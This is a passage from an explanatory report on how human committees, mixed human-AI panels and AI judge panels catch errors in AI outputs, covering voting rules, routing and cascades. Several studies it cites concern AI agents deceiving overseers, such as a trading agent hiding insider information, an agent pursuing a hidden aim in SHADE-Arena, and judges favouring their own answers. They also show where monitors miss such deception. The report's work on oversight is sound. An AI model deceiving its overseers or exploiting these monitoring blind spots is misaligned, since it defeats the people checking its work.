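| In both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, the committees gained 2.7 percentage points from voting, about a third of what they would have gained if their members' errors had been independent. AI help in the workshop made individuals better but reduced that share to about a quarter, perhaps because everyone had learned the same way of looking at a scan. AI help during the task raised the share to at least three-quarters.

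Surprisingly, advice from a single AI system made the trainees' errors less alike. He and colleagues suggest that trainees developed more individual ways of judging by comparing the AI's reading with their own. A simpler explanation is that unaided novices tend to fail on the same difficult scans, and the AI helped most of them with those, leaving more scattered mistakes. The trainees also didn't simply copy the AI, which would have made their errors identical. Those who had help only during the task rejected its answer 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right.

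In a second experiment, trainees had AI help for the first 15 scans and none for the rest. They were still more accurate on the later scans than trainees who had never had help, and their errors still overlapped less.

Trainees who had AI help only during the task were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms, but they caught about 71% of the cancers, compared with 79% for those with no help. Their committees were no more accurate than the AI alone. Only the trainees who had AI help at both stages formed committees that beat it. These were novices working through 30 scans, so the results are weak evidence about experienced radiologists, but they suggest that when people receive AI help can matter as much as whether they receive it.

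### Two-person checks in the EU AI Act

European law will soon require a second checker for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone.

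The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm, including arrests. The article takes effect for these systems on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

This is the unanimity rule again, and the second check adds nothing if the second person always copies the first. The word "separately" suggests that the checkers should work independently, but Article 14(5) does not explicitly ban showing the second checker the first one's verdict. The English screening records suggest that it matters whether the second checker sees that verdict. Even if the two were kept strictly separate, they could make the same error because both start from the same match proposed by the same system.

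There is also no agreed way to test whether such oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which take little effort but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments that measure whether people catch a system's errors. Two signatures on a form would satisfy a checklist, whereas an experiment could mix known false matches into the checkers' normal work and count how many the first checker confirms and how many of those the second one rejects.

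## Human committees checking AI outputs, and panels that mix people and models

Researchers have begun running such experiments on AI outputs, using items whose correct answers they know. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave people and AI models the same 3,957 items from eight datasets, including possibly deceptive messages, records of agents at work and factual questions. They hired 416 raters through Prolific, a marketplace for study participants, and collected 35,613 judgments. Each item received three judgments from people working alone and three more from people using each of two kinds of AI help. Raters answered separately, and the most common of the three answers counted as the committee's.

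Committees beat single raters, though usually only slightly on yes-or-no questions such as whether a message is deceptive. Committees and models often made different mistakes, so combining them could in principle have corrected many errors. But Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to do it.

### Committees against single raters

On the 3,163 items kept for testing, single raters were right 58.9% of the time on average, and committees were right 64.6% of the time. The last column shows Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the study's two main models.

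| Dataset (test items) | Task | One rater | Committee of three | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench (1,227) | Mark four statements about a culture true or false | 60.2% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| SafeAgent (511) | Decide whether a household robot should refuse a task | 82.9% | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| Attune (412) | Pick the reply that a user preferred | 47.0% | 46.1% | 53.4% |
| Liar's Bench (371) | Decide whether an AI message is deceptive | 45.8% | 46.9% | 46.6% |
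| FACTS (240) | Answer factual questions | 71.2% | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| BBEH-Safety (238) | Solve reasoning puzzles | 35.7% | 39.9% | 49.2% |
| SHADE-Arena (106) | Decide whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious | 56.0% | 61.0% | 68.9% |
| Diff-Aware (58) | Answer questions about bias and fairness | 37.9% | 37.9% | 84.5% |

Nearly three-quarters of the overall gain comes from CulturalBench. Each of its questions requires four true-or-false judgments, which can be wrong in 15 ways, so two raters who err often give different answers and can't outvote a third who is right. Raters who err on FACTS also often give different answers, because they write their own. On the other six datasets together, committees gained only about 1.5 percentage points.

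On a yes-or-no question, everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer. Three independent raters who each judged 82.9% of the robot tasks correctly would reach 92.2% by majority vote, but the committees reached only 84.7%, so the same tasks must have misled several raters. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided ratings for that dataset, so the exact figure is uncertain.

An earlier experiment with more than 420 participants had similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report that majority voting raised accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9% across eight datasets. It added about ten points on questions about long texts and on questions that required a web search. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on one deception test, did not change on another and fell by 1.6 points on the third. Each of these tests had only about 60 items, so the differences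 amount to a few items at most.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five equally accurate raters with independent errors would have been right about 90% of the time, so the actual vote achieved a little over a third of that improvement over a single rater.

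All these figures are average-member comparisons. The raters changed from item to item, so no committee had a fixed best member to beat.

### Three experts who voted and then argued

A smaller study does allow a comparison between a panel and its best member. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, had three experts check the work of three AI coding agents. Each agent attempted 55 tasks with 365 requirements in total, and each expert decided separately whether the agent had met each requirement. This took about 58 person-hours. The experts then spent another 28.5 person-hours debating until they agreed on every verdict. The table shows how often the separate verdicts differed from the agreed ones.

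| Coding agent | Weakest expert | Average expert | Best expert | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 16.7% | 10.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 23.8% | 15.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| OpenHands | 21.9% | 14.3% | 10.1% | 5.7% |

The majority vote beat the best expert on all three agents. However, the same three people produced both the votes and the agreed verdicts, which favours the majority. An expert who was right but failed to persuade the other two would count as wrong.

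The debate overturned the majority on 61 of 1,095 verdicts, or about one in 18, and took roughly 28 person-minutes for each verdict it changed. Some of these changes were probably corrections, since Zhuge and colleagues describe experts conceding mistakes when others showed them evidence. Nobody checked the agreed verdicts against an independent record, so we can't tell how many of the changes were improvements.

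Panels can save time by debating only their larger disagreements. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people rated test questions separately, then met to discuss those where their ratings differed by two or more points. A majority vote settled the rest. In the meetings, the raters traced their disagreements to misread terms, gaps in knowledge and cultural differences, and sometimes a rater could no longer explain a score.

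A second pass can help even when the same person does it. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters went back over errors that they or a colleague had marked in machine translations. Two separate groups of raters agreed with each other more after the second pass, whether they had reviewed their own marks or a colleague's. When the researchers planted false error marks, raters removed most of them, but a minority of raters often left them in place. A reviewer who starts from someone else's marks may therefore keep some false alarms.

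The coding study also tested AI judges. Yu's figure of 0.3% disagreement for a judge that could inspect the work seems to come from this study, where it is only the difference between the judge's and the experts' overall pass rates for OpenHands, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The inspecting judge disagreed with the experts' agreed verdicts on 9.6% of individual requirements, and a simpler judge on 39.6%. The inspecting judge still did slightly better than the best single expert on OpenHands, and cost about 2% as much as the whole human evaluation.

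### People and models make different mistakes

Across all 3,957 items in the study by Shi and colleagues, committees working without AI help were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. The scores are close partly because the researchers wanted datasets on which both people and models made mistakes, and excluded several on which a model was already right about 96% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that a committee of three paid strangers generally matches a good model.

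| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items. A selector that always chose the right answer when either source had it would therefore have scored 78.0%, the oracle accuracy. The committee's and Sonnet's mistakes still overlapped a good deal. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

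On the test items, errors were more correlated between the two models, Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash (0.60), than between people and models (0.41). Pairing a human committee with either model gave an oracle accuracy of 78.1% to 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for the two models together. Committees were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The best member to add to a panel may therefore not be the most accurate candidate.

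A simple vote would lose much of this advantage. If the committee, Sonnet and Gemini each had one vote, the two models would outvote the committee whenever they gave the same wrong answer. Both models were wrong on 25.1% of test items, and when their wrong answers differed, the committee could at best force a tie.

Oracle accuracy also overstates how much a weak partner contributes. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on about half of the items the model gets wrong, so pairing a coin with a model that is right 65.3% of the time would give an oracle accuracy of about 83%. That is higher than the committees achieved with Sonnet. CulturalBench and FACTS provide better evidence that people knew things the model didn't, because guesses rarely succeed on them. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 10.9% of CulturalBench items and 10.0% of FACTS items.

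### Deceptive messages and unsafe tasks

On Liar's Bench, the committees were right 46.9% of the time, Sonnet 46.6% and Gemini 42.6%, all worse than a coin toss. On SHADE-Arena, where an agent may be pursuing a hidden aim while doing its assigned work, Sonnet (68.9%) and Gemini (71.7%) did better than people (61.0%). But some of SHADE-Arena's labels are doubtful. In one record that the researchers reread, the agent had leaked data, as the model said, but the label apparently recorded only whether the hidden task had succeeded.

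People and models made different kinds of mistakes, an important difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. The table compares committees with Sonnet on two groups of items for which Shi and colleagues counted each kind of mistake separately. One group contains short household tasks, some of them unsafe. The other contains reports from a simulated trading agent that had received inside information and might be hiding this from its manager.

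| | Household tasks | Trading reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items that only the committee caught | 48 | 0 |
| Flawed items that only Sonnet caught | 2 | 4 |
| Sound items that only the committee rejected | 15 | 2 |
| Sound items that only Sonnet rejected | 1 | 31 |

Suppose a developer already uses Sonnet and adds a human committee under the unanimity rule, which lets either one reject an item. On household tasks, this catches 48 more unsafe requests but adds 15 false alarms, which looks like a worthwhile tradeoff. On the trading reports, it catches no more deception and adds two false alarms. The committee would be useful there only if rejecting a report required objections from both Sonnet and the committee. That rule removes 31 false alarms but misses four deceptive reports.

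The same two evaluators therefore need opposite rules on different tasks, and the developer would need labelled examples to tell which to use. In an ordinary household, where nearly all requests are safe, the extra false alarms could easily outnumber the unsafe requests caught.

### Why routing gained so little

Shi and colleagues mostly tried to combine people and models by routing, or choosing one source's answer for each item. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Pooled over all the test items, the best result was about one point above Sonnet alone, while perfect routing would have added 12 points.

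The main obstacle is that confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the three human raters. Because these signals are so weak, one fitted rule always selected Gemini's answer and missed all 418 corrections people could have made.

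This failure was worst on the safety tasks. Three routing methods all missed about 59% of the available human corrections on SafeAgent, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, compared with 3% or 4% on the other five datasets. One of these methods compared how consistently Sonnet and the raters answered. On 39 unsafe household tasks that the committee had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, and the method kept that answer because it measured consistency and could not detect repeated errors.

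Knowing what kind of mistake a model makes can be more useful than knowing its confidence. On CulturalBench, usually only one of the four statements is true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, the committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 96 items, while Sonnet was right and the committee wrong on 23. Using the committee's answers in those cases would have gotten 73 more items right, or about six points on that dataset. This rule was found in hindsight, though, and telling Sonnet that usually one statement is true might work just as well.

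Routing did work in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. They ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When that share was 62% or less, they used the human majority verdict instead. This happened for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

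The AI was rarely wrong when it was confident. Routing requires this, and it was not true in the safety tasks. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. When Xu and colleagues fitted their rules on separate items, routing added only 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy.

### When raters see the model's answer

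People can also consult a model before they answer. Shi and colleagues tried two versions of this. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Committees were right 62.5% of the time on their own, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. When the model was right, seeing its suggestions raised committee accuracy by 7.3 points for Sonnet and 11.5 for Gemini. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini. The share of all items on which Sonnet was wrong and the committee was right therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

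In one example, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. Three people working alone all judged the second message deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included both answers, with an argument that the message was truthful. Two of the three raters who read them accepted the message as truthful, so the majority verdict changed from right to wrong.

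These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that raters were assigned to conditions at random, so some of the differences may come from the raters themselves. Committee size also distorted an early version of the results. On FACTS, committees working alone initially had about seven ratings per question and assisted ones about three, which made assistance look worse than it was. The researchers removed the extra ratings before publishing, but unequal panel sizes could distort any comparison of panels in the same way.

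Other experiments suggest that the harm depends on what raters are shown. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on sentences on which their AI fact-checker had low confidence. Showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning improved their accuracy where the AI was right but significantly reduced it where the AI was wrong. Search results and quotations without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and left it roughly unchanged where the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). Combining the majority verdicts of people who had this evidence with the AI's high-confidence verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

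Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers and found that this did no harm even when the model was wrong, although they tested only items where the model had low confidence. They also tried splitting questions into parts, which helped with reading and fact-finding but not with detecting deception. They suspect this is because the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI was behaving deceptively.

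In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had already filled in, and those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors uncorrected. A committee made up of such people might therefore let through many of the same mistakes.

AI advice made errors less alike among the Chinese trainees who read chest scans, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Shi and colleagues, who measured people's overlap with the model rather than with each other. Advice could reduce overlap among people by correcting their scattered mistakes, while increasing their overlap with the model by adding the model's own. Overlap with the model matters more for a panel that is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Collecting people's verdicts before showing them the model's is a sensible precaution, though Shi and colleagues suggest this only as something to test.

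### More raters or more items

A developer with money for 3,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 3,000 outputs or three for each of 1,000. If the aim is to estimate a system's average quality, one rating per output is usually better. Suppose true quality has variance s² across outputs, and each rating adds independent noise with variance e². With N outputs and K ratings of each, the variance of the estimated average is s²/N + e²/(NK). For a fixed budget B = NK, this equals (Ks² + e²)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. Rating a new output reduces both terms of the variance, while rating the same output again reduces only the noise term. This assumes that additional outputs cost nothing and that one person's bias doesn't affect many ratings.

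The answer changes if the developer needs to know how opinion on each output is divided, or which answer most people would give. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran simulations that resampled large sets of real ratings to find how many ratings it takes to show that one model reproduces human verdicts slightly better than another. When they compared the models' verdicts with the most common human label, the best design for potentially toxic comments used one rater per comment and 500 ratings in total. For potentially unsafe conversations, it used 40 raters per conversation and 5,000 ratings in total.

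The usual three to five ratings per item were therefore too many for one dataset and far too few for the other. The toxicity result was also calculated as if each comment had its own raters, but the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. Accounting for this in the simulation raised the required number from 500 to 2,500. Ratings from one person all reflect that person's habits, so they provide less information than the same number from different people.

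Other work also finds that the best split between relabelling old examples and labelling new ones depends on the purpose. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained image classifiers on deliberately corrupted labels and found that relabelling old examples became more valuable as the labels got noisier. Li and colleagues cite a result by Dorner and Hardt that, for certain two-way comparisons, labelling new items can be better when the budget is large enough.

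A model can also score everything while people check a random sample. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that the best share for people to check depends on the AI's relative cost and error. If the developer corrects the AI's average score by its average error on the checked sample, the best share is √(cm / (1 − m)), where c is the AI's cost as a fraction of a person's and m is its mean squared error as a fraction of the variance in human scores. With c at 1/50 and m at 1/4, people should check about 8% of items. This gives a good estimate of average quality, but people never see the other 92%, so they won't catch any flaws the AI misses there.

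Using a panel on some outputs and leaving the rest unchecked can let more flawed outputs reach users than having one reviewer check each output. Suppose 30 of 3,000 outputs are flawed and, as before, each reviewer catches 60% of flaws. One reviewer per output catches 18 flawed outputs on average. Three reviewers on each of 1,000 randomly chosen outputs catch about nine under the unanimity rule and six or seven by majority vote, while 20 flawed outputs receive no review. A panel makes more sense for the riskiest outputs, or when the developer can hold back all unchecked outputs.

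Experience may improve accuracy more than extra votes do. When Jain and colleagues repeated their fact-checking task with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, single raters were right 82.7% of the time, more often than the majority vote of five or six raters in the first round. Some weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. In the second round, showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

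## Experiments in which AI judges vote separately

A panel of AI judges costs so little that a developer can use it to evaluate every output rather than just a sample. Panels whose members vote separately usually beat their average member, and some have beaten a larger, more expensive judge. But they have rarely beaten their best member by much.

### Three small models against GPT-4

Papers on AI juries usually trace the practice to Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere. Their 2024 panel combined three small models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4, then the usual choice for a single judge. On five of the six datasets, two of which used HotpotQA questions, judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the sixth, they compared responses to 500 difficult chatbot prompts.

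The table gives agreement with human labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on three of the datasets, where the panel decided by majority.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The paper's main claim is that the panel beats GPT-4, an outside judge that cost seven to eight times as much. This is closest to the equal-cost comparison, except that the panel had the smaller budget. The published scores also allow a comparison with the panel's best member, which the panel beat by 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets and lost to by 0.006 on the third. The panel did better on the chatbot prompts, where its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.917 with the public's ranking, compared with 0.883 for its best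 members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

Later work sometimes cites Verga and colleagues' paper for claims it didn't test. Kohli, for example, cites it for the expectation that judges from different companies are close to independent, but the paper measured the judges' agreement with people, not how often the judges made the same mistakes.

GPT-4 was also a weak baseline on this task. On Natural Questions, it agreed with people less than did a simple program that looked for the reference answer in the text (0.651). Telling GPT-4 not to overthink closed nearly three-quarters of its gap to the panel. Haiku alone came within 0.014 of the panel on all three datasets, and it necessarily cost less than a panel that included it. A developer who had known to pick Haiku would have gained very little from adding the other two judges.

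The panel had a clearer advantage in reducing bias. On the harder version of HotpotQA, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy scores that judges gave various models with the scores people gave them. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On another dataset, each judge overrated its own answers more than any other judge overrated them. A panel reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If one judge in three overrates its own model by six points and the other two are fair, the average is still two points too high.

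### Unanimous juries for database code

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the unanimity rule on code written by AI models. They wrote 82 requests for information from an online shop's database, such as sales totals by category, and had 15 open models turn each request into a database query. The six most accurate models then each judged all 492 queries that the six had written. With each query, the judges saw the original request and the database's structure.

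Ullah and Serwadda ran each query on ten copies of the database, each filled with different data. They counted a query as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten copies. They then calculated what each of the 63 possible committees of one to six judges would have decided under the unanimity rule.

They measured the true-positive rate (the share of correct queries accepted) and the false-positive rate (the share of wrong queries accepted). Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the query is correct.

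The best single judges had a J just below 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best committees of two or three still accepted almost all correct queries, but they also accepted only a little under 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected many more correct ones, and the single committee of six continued the trend. Ullah and Serwadda recommend small committees of strong models, but even the best of these seem a weak filter if wrong queries can do serious damage.

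A committee's membership mattered more than its size. Under the unanimity rule, a new member can only add rejections, so it helps only if the queries it newly rejects are mostly wrong. Suppose two judges together accept 96% of correct queries and 56% of wrong ones, so J is 0.40. Adding a third judge that rejects a further 20% of all wrong queries and 4% of all correct ones raises J to 0.56. Adding one that instead rejects a further 5% of all wrong queries and 15% of all correct ones lowers J to 0.30.

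Skill at writing queries is evidently an unreliable guide to skill at judging them. Google's codegemma-7b wrote correct queries for almost all the requests but was the worst of the six judges, with a J near or below zero for almost every model whose queries it judged. Ullah and Serwadda do see support for choosing judges that are good at writing code, because OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, often appeared in the best committees.

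Results also depended on which model had written the query. Judging alone, gpt-oss-120b had a J above 0.8 on queries by codellama-34b, about twice its overall J. Codellama-34b's J on its own queries was about zero. A model that misreads "how many customers" as "how many orders" will probably write the wrong query and then approve it, while a judge that reads the request correctly can notice the mistake. Ullah and Serwadda did not test this explanation.

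Chance may also explain much of the difference between writers. Five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, so each wrote few wrong queries. If a model wrote only four, accepting one more of them would raise a committee's false-positive rate for that model by 25 percentage points.

### Choosing the members

If membership matters this much, developers should test several panels before using one. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, tested 455 three-judge panels by comparing their majority verdicts with three clinicians' labels for responses to 75 tasks. The best panel's agreement with individual clinicians averaged 0.732, compared with 0.640 between the clinicians themselves.

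The best of the 455 panels may owe part of its score to luck, so the researchers also chose panels on some tasks and tested them on others, and agreement fell only to 0.726. They caution against concluding that the panel is more expert than the clinicians, because a majority vote of three cancels some of the noise in an individual's verdict. The same caution applies to the medical jury in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which also beat the agreement between clinicians.

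A panel with no judges in common with the winning panel ranked the tested chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. The choice of judges may therefore matter little for ranking chatbots by their average scores, where individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but it can still matter a great deal for deciding whether to accept a particular response.

Developers can also use human labels to learn what each combination of verdicts means, for example that one judge's objection usually signals a flaw while another's rarely does. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that the size of the panel should then depend on how many labels are available. Three judges who each accept or reject can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and nine judges can produce 512. With a few hundred labels, most of the 512 patterns would appear rarely or never, so developers couldn't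 reliably estimate what those patterns mean, and the larger panel could perform worse as a result.

### A jury that scored hospital diagnoses

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI models on real cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. This required more than 10,000 scores, far too many for specialists to supply, so the researchers averaged the scores from a jury of three models: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

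A companion paper, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), compared the AI jury with human specialists on 300 cases that pairs of specialists had already diagnosed. The specialists scored one AI diagnosis per case from 1 to 5 for accuracy, reasoning, patient safety and the list of alternatives considered. They also scored 30 diagnoses by the hospital's own doctors. The jurors scored the same diagnoses, using the specialists' diagnoses as the answer key.

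All three jurors were stricter than the specialists. Bassett and colleagues put the difference at about one point, but it appears somewhat smaller from the averages in the companion paper, which were 2.5 to 3.3 for the jurors and 3.0 to 3.7 for the human panels. Averaging the jurors' scores can't correct a tendency they all share, so the researchers used the specialists' scores to convert each juror's scores to the human scale. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting conversion that never reverses the order of two scores.

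The jury was better at ranking diagnoses than at matching the specialists' exact scores. Its accuracy scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the specialists' scores. A second human panel, which rescored 30 of the diagnoses with the same answer key, reached 0.40. However, o3 by itself matched the specialists' exact scores more closely than the jury's average did.

Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, where an evaluator rated a diagnosis at least three points safer than specialists who had given it a 1 or 2. The published rates imply that specialists rated 95 diagnoses this dangerous. At least one juror made a severe error on eight of them, and at least two jurors did on five. The three jurors made 15 severe errors in total, so all three must have made one on exactly two diagnoses. From these counts, one can work out how the jury would have done if it had used the lowest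 of its three scores.

| Evaluator | Severe errors | Share of dangerous diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 7.4% |
| Average of the three scores | 4 | 4.2% |
| Lowest of the three scores | 2 | 2.1% |

The average did better than the typical juror but worse than o3. Taking the lowest score, which resembles the unanimity rule, would have beaten all of them, but it would have made an already strict jury stricter. These differences amount to a few diagnoses, so they illustrate the rule's effect but don't establish its size.

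The second human panel's severe-error rate was 16.7%, but the panel saw so few dangerous diagnoses that this could mean one error in six. The rate is therefore weak evidence that AI jurors are safer than doctors. The answer key also had mistakes. In one of the supposed severe errors, the specialists had marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it.

Unlike the eight models in Ansari and colleagues' study, these jurors did not favour their own answers. One likely reason is that they had an answer key, so their preferences about style had less influence on their judgements.

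### Calling another judge only when in doubt

Using a full panel for every output means paying for every judge even when the answer is obvious. A cascade saves money by letting a cheap judge decide when it is confident and passing the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra.

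Li and colleagues asked JEV which of two responses was better, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. If JEV's confidence was at least 90%, its verdict stood. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without access to JEV's verdict. Li and colleagues chose this threshold using a separate set of 96 pairs. In a later live test on two new sets of questions, they used thresholds of 95% and 99%, each chosen using 100 labelled pairs from the relevant set.

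| Test set | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| Difficult correctness questions (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade matched GPT-6 closely in each case, but it saved much less on the harder questions because JEV was seldom confident about them. It works because JEV tends to be unsure when it is wrong. On the first two sets combined, the cascade sent 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, and these included 85% of JEV's errors.

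Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested cascades, which use a second judge only for some cases, on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. JEV judged first, and the second judge was a cheaper model from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. The cascades could usually match the best of those three models for less than half its cost. But they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the threshold for using the second judge after seeing the results.

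The limit came from JEV's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of them from tasks that used rating scales and checked how the other judges had rated the same items. The others gave the same wrong rating 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated nearly as many of the errors, so paying for a stronger second judge would not have helped much. Some of these errors may not be clear mistakes, since people had often disagreed about the same items.

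The two papers probably reached different results because they used different tasks. In an earlier count of 350 difficult questions, JEV got 75 wrong, and GPT-6 answered 60 of those 75 correctly. Many of those questions involved mathematics, code or logic, where a stronger model can work out the answer. An essay rating has no such answer, and a stronger model may make the same mistake about what deserves a 4.

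When every judge is confidently wrong, the cascade accepts the first judge's verdict without consulting the others. Li and colleagues found something close to this when they asked judges whether chatbot responses contained invented facts, without giving them a source to check against. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were right 54% to 56% of the time, with average confidence between 91% and 96%. JEV was no more confident in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could have separated them. Consulting GPT-5.4 would have helped little, because it was about as inaccurate as JEV and similarly confident.

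A judge's confidence can also be misleading when a wrong answer is well presented. On pairs where the worse response was more elaborately written, JEV was wrong on 26 of the 151 pairs it judged with 90% to 95% confidence. When the two responses had the same style, it was wrong on 7 of 136. This is worrying for outputs made to look good to an evaluator, because polish can both mislead the cheap judge and keep it from escalating the pair.

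### Calling a person when judges disagree

Another approach treats disagreement between judges as the sign of doubt. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes a system in which several small models check a chatbot's replies against legal requirements, and a person decides if their scores differ by more than a set amount. Dussert tested the judges on 49 labelled examples but left the disagreement rule for later work. The judges agreed with the labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions reduced one judge's agreement by as much as 25 percentage points, so some disagreements might reflect question order more than uncertainty about the law.

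The table shows what such a rule can miss, assuming that three judges are each right 70% of the time and that a person who never errs decides whenever the judges disagree. It uses the earlier model of partly correlated votes.

| Judges' errors | Outputs sent to the person | Wrong verdicts that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63.0% | 2.7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| Identical | 0% | 30.0% |

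As the judges' errors become more alike, the system needs less human time and lets more mistakes through. A manager who tracked only the number of disagreements might think the judges were improving. To detect the problem, the manager also has to check a random sample of the outputs the judges agreed on.

A system can also decide after each verdict whether another judge is worth its cost. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) notes that this depends on which judges have already voted. A judge from another company may look useful but be redundant given the existing verdicts. The system has to decide using only the information it has before it calls the next judge, so it can't use that judge's confidence or the correct answer.

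### A mixed panel or one judge asked repeatedly

A developer could ask one strong judge three times instead of using three different judges. None of the studies above compared a mixed panel with a strong judge run enough times to cost the same. Their results still provide considerable evidence about what each option can achieve.

Suppose a judge's score contains a persistent error, which is the same whenever it reads a given output, and a random error, which changes from run to run. If these have variances B and V across outputs, averaging k runs leaves an error variance of:

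B + V/k

For k different judges with the same B and V, whose persistent errors have correlation r, the earlier formula for the average of correlated errors gives:

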